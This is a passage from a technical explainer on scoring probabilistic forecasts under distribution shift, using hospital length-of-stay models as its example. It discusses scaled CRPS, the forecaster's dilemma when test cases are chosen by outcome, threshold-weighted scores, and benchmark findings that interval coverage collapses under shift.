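An evaluator could also subtract the part of the expected score that would remain even with a perfect forecast. Fishkov and colleagues give formulas for estimating this part from an ensemble. The simplest, for normal forecasts, divides the average stated spread by √π. Under shift, this would be circular because the estimate depends on the model's own stated spread. For the model that keeps its spread of 1 day, the estimate would be 0.564 days on both wards, so the evaluator would attribute the whole rise in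 the score to the model's forecasts, even if nobody could have predicted the geriatric stays more accurately.

### When a few large errors dominate

Since CRPS is in the units of the outcome, cases with large errors contribute most to the average. Suppose a calibrated model has errors with a spread of 1 day for 90% of patients and 10 days for the other 10%. The hard 10% then supply 53% of the mean CRPS. (They would supply 92% of the mean squared error.)

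This can lead to a poor choice between models. Suppose one model states a quarter of the correct spread for the easy 90% of patients and the correct spread for the rest, while another states a quarter of the correct spread only for the hard 10%. Their CRPS values exceed the best attainable by 0.105 and 0.117 days respectively, so the first model scores better, although it is overconfident for nine times as many patients.

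Bolin and Wallin found a similar imbalance in a model of pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Removing about 20 of the segments with the largest expected counts halved the average CRPS. They note that the same happens on maps with unevenly spaced measurements, because predictions far from any measurement are the most uncertain and so dominate the average. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) raises the same concern about forecasts of extreme rainfall at different locations.

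Bolin and Wallin base their solution on a property they call local scale invariance. Suppose the true distribution has a spread of σ, and a forecast's centre or spread is off by a small, fixed fraction of σ. A score is locally scale invariant if the loss in expected score is the same for every σ. The log score has this property. For CRPS, the loss is proportional to σ, and for squared error it is proportional to σ². They don't require the score itself to be independent of scale, because such a score would ignore sharpness.

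They then construct a version of CRPS with this property, the scaled CRPS. Written as a penalty, it is

scaled CRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are again independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the distance to the outcome relative to the forecast's own spread. On its own it would reward ever wider forecasts, and the logarithm counteracts this. The score is strictly proper, and an evaluator can calculate it from the same samples as CRPS.

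The next table shows how much a wrong spread adds to the expected score for normal errors.

| Stated spread ÷ true spread | Excess CRPS, true spread 1 | Excess CRPS, true spread 10 | Excess scaled CRPS, any true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234 | 2.34 | infinite |
| 0.25 | 0.117 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 2.83 | 0.234 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.469 | 4.69 | 0.42 |

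The scaled CRPS reverses CRPS's ranking of the two overconfident models in the example. The excess is 1.10 for the model that is overconfident about 90% of patients and 0.12 for the other. Like the log score but unlike CRPS, the scaled CRPS also penalises halving a spread more than doubling it.

A score that treats all scales equally can also make it easier to identify the right model. Bolin and Wallin simulated series of 600 observations whose volatility varied over time, and checked how often each score ranked the correct model above two models with the wrong overall volatility. The scaled CRPS and the log score did almost equally well, and CRPS did considerably worse.

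The scaled CRPS is infinite for a forecast with no spread, so it can't be used to compare a distribution with a single number or to score an ensemble whose members all agree. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant inside the logarithm, with a matching change to the rest of the formula, but the user has to choose the constant. Unlike the CRPS, the scaled score isn't in days, and changing the units adds a constant to every score. It also still grows in proportion to very large errors, so outliers remain a problem. Capping the distances would limit their effect, but a fixed cap gives too little weight to cases that have a truly large spread and does little about outliers among cases with a small spread.

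Sometimes the weighting in CRPS is what the user wants. Bolin and Wallin give the example of predicting the number of disease cases in counties of different sizes. Treating all counties equally would give each resident of a small county more influence on the result than each resident of a large one. Similarly, a hospital that pays for each day a bed is in use has reason to care more about a 10-day error than a 1-day error.

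The scaled CRPS doesn't make scores comparable across datasets either. If a calibrated model's errors and stated spreads both triple, the score rises by ½ ln 3, or about 0.55.

### Opposite failures with the same score

If a model's CRPS rises from 0.564 to 0.798 after a shift, its stated spreads may have shrunk to zero, they may have become 2.83 times too wide, or its errors and stated spreads may both have grown by 41%. The earlier calculations gave the same expected CRPS in all three cases.

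Less extreme failures can also have equal CRPS, such as a spread four times too small and one 2.17 times too large, which both give 0.681. The consequences differ greatly for a hospital that reserves beds using the model's 90% intervals. The first model's intervals contain 32% of outcomes, while the second's contain more than 99.9% but are far wider than necessary. The scaled CRPS and the log score would differ between these two forecasts, but each gives equal scores to other pairs of narrow and wide forecasts.

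The remedy is to report a measure that shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Interval coverage below the stated level indicates that the intervals are too narrow, and coverage above it indicates that they are too wide. The constant k from the rescaling method described earlier also distinguishes the two. Coverage should be reported with the average interval width, because a model can always reach 90% coverage by stating enormous intervals. These checks should also be run on separate groups of shifted cases, since intervals that are too narrow in one group and too wide in another can cancel out in the overall coverage, as they did for forecaster C.

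### Choosing test cases by their outcomes

An evaluator who has no shifted data may try to create some by selecting unusual cases from an ordinary test set. If the model forecasts length of hospital stay, the evaluator can safely select patients by age or ward, but selecting those who turned out to stay longest means that CRPS no longer rewards honest forecasts.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulation like the weather example in the opening section. The simulation draws a number μ with variance 1/3, then an outcome around μ with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ, and the unconditional forecaster always states the long-run distribution. A third forecaster, the extremist, knows μ but adds 2.5 to the centre of every forecast.

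| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist does worst by far over all cases but beats the perfect forecaster on the largest 5% of outcomes. An outcome is usually that large because μ was somewhat high and the remaining, unpredictable noise was very high. These outcomes average about 2.06, but μ averages only 0.69 in these cases, so the perfect forecasts look much too low even though they are unbiased over all cases.

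Lerch and colleagues call the resulting conflict the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasters only after a disaster, their best strategy is to predict disaster every time. The paper's examples include the Italian seismologists who were convicted in 2012 for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake and later acquitted on appeal.

Suppose a forecaster believes the outcome has density g(y), and the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. The forecast with the best expected score then has a density proportional to w(y) × g(y) instead of g(y). Scoring only stays above 14 days means using a weight of 1 above 14 and 0 below it. A model that estimates a 5% chance of a patient staying that long would therefore get its best expected score by reporting 100%.

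The effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scores best even on the extreme cases if μ determines most of the outcome. The danger is greater for hospital stays, which are hard to predict. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, prompting someone to ask whether the forecast had predicted such high demand. Even a calibrated forecast will look too low on days selected because the shop sold out.

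Selecting by inputs is safe because the forecaster knows them before making the forecast. Among patients over 80, the best forecast for each patient is still the true distribution given everything known about that patient, so forecasting that distribution still gives the best expected average score. In the simulation, selecting the 5% of occasions with the highest μ gives a CRPS of 0.46 for the perfect forecaster, about 0.88 for the unconditional one and 2.05 for the extremist, so the order stays correct. The selection must not use information that arrived after the forecast. For example, selecting patients who later developed a complication would bring the bias back, because complications lengthen stays.

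Lerch and colleagues note that grouping cases by the forecast itself also causes no problems. This works for checking one model, but two models may put different patients in the "long stay" group, so their scores would cover different cases.

An evaluator who really does care about extreme outcomes can instead give more weight to high thresholds, as mentioned earlier. The formula for this threshold-weighted CRPS is

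twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

To emphasize long stays, we could set w(z) to 1 above 14 days and 0 below. The score remains proper because the weight depends on the threshold z rather than on the outcome y, and we keep every case in the test set.

The threshold-weighted score therefore penalizes false alarms. Suppose a model predicts a stay of 16 days with a spread of 2, and the patient leaves after 9. An evaluator who selected only long stays would ignore this patient. The threshold-weighted score gives the model a penalty of 1.19 days for the probability it put on stays above 14 days. In the simulation, the same kind of weighting ranks the extremist last again when applied to thresholds above 1.64.

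If the weight drops to zero below the threshold, the score can't distinguish two forecasts that agree above it. Such a score barely separated the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one (0.018 against 0.019), while a score whose weight rises smoothly around the same threshold separated them better (0.053 against 0.062). Lerch and colleagues also found that focusing on the tail doesn't necessarily make it easier to detect the better forecast. When they compared a correct normal forecast with a heavier-tailed one, statistical tests based on weighted scores generally did no better than tests based on the ordinary scores. The reason to use the weighted score is that the user's decisions depend on the tail.

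### What happens to stated spreads in practice

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) ran an early broad test of regression models under shift. They collected eight image datasets, with tasks such as counting cells and estimating the volume of a heart chamber. They adjusted every method's 90% intervals on unshifted validation data until exactly 90% of outcomes fell inside, then measured coverage on shifted test data.

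On two baseline datasets with no shift, all five of the common methods they tested stayed close to 90%. On six real-world datasets with shifts, none of them reached 90%:

- On satellite images from new African countries and brain scans from new patients, coverage was 82–89%.
- On heart images, where the models had trained on the smaller volume at the end of a contraction and had to predict the larger volume just before one, it was 60–80%.
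- On tissue slides from other hospitals, it was mostly 55–70%.

One of the five methods, conformal prediction, sets the width of its intervals from the errors on held-out calibration cases. It guarantees the stated coverage if the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that their order carries no information. Distribution shift generally violates this condition, and the method became overconfident too.

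Averages can make such failures look milder than they are. In one experiment, models were trained on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested on images with 1 to 200. An ensemble's coverage fell to about 59%. If the test counts were evenly spread and coverage stayed at 90% within the training range, coverage outside that range was below 30%. The training images were selected by their outcome, the cell count, but the forecaster's dilemma probably matters little here because a synthetic image nearly determines the count.

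Gustafsson and colleagues also let models reject images that produced unfamiliar internal features. In the same cell-counting test, one model rejected 46% of the images, and its coverage rose from 54% to 89%. On the heart images, the model rejected 29% of cases, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. Detecting unfamiliar images therefore doesn't find every case where the spread is too small.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods with 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets, at three levels of shift. The mildest was an ordinary random split. In the "soft" shift, test cases were skewed towards one end of the range of a variable such as air temperature but still overlapped with the training data. In the "hard" shift, five datasets required predictions entirely outside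 the training range, such as the strength of concrete older than any specimen in the training set. The other two involved a new kind of engine fault and air-quality sensor readings that continued into winter. Most of these shifts are defined by an input, so they avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

On the random split, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under the hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval, and the methods' rankings showed no statistically detectable difference. Coverage fell more where prediction errors had grown more (rank correlation 0.74).

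These failures would have little effect on CRPS. If errors are normal and centred on the prediction, a 95% interval that contains 75% of outcomes has a spread 1.7 times too small, and one that contains 40% has a spread 3.7 times too small. These spreads raise the expected CRPS by only 5% and 20% over correct spreads for the same errors. Doubling the errors while keeping the spreads correct raises it by 100%. On data like these, a change in CRPS would therefore mostly reflect the larger errors, even where the intervals had become useless.

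Lawal and colleagues found that methods failed in different ways. Intervals from tree-based models stopped changing beyond the training range. Ensembles still ranked their errors correctly but predicted spreads that were too small, so AURC could look good while coverage was poor. Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. These intervals would score well on coverage alone, but CRPS would penalise their width.

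The twelfth method reweights the calibration cases to resemble the new data, and abstains by giving an infinite interval when too few of them are relevant. Its coverage stayed near 95% on the cases it answered, but under the hard shift it abstained on 85% of cases on average, and it covered only 67% of the few concrete specimens it answered. An infinitely wide forecast has no finite CRPS, so an evaluator would have to leave out the abstentions. The method would then be scored on a different and probably easier set of cases than the other methods.

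Lawal and colleagues tuned every method using only data from the original setting, as a developer would have to do before deployment. Improvements on that data predicted improvements under the soft shift but not under the hard shift, where the rank correlation was 0.04. For Gaussian processes, the choice of kernel (the function that determines how similar two cases are) could change coverage under the hard shift by up to 47 percentage points.
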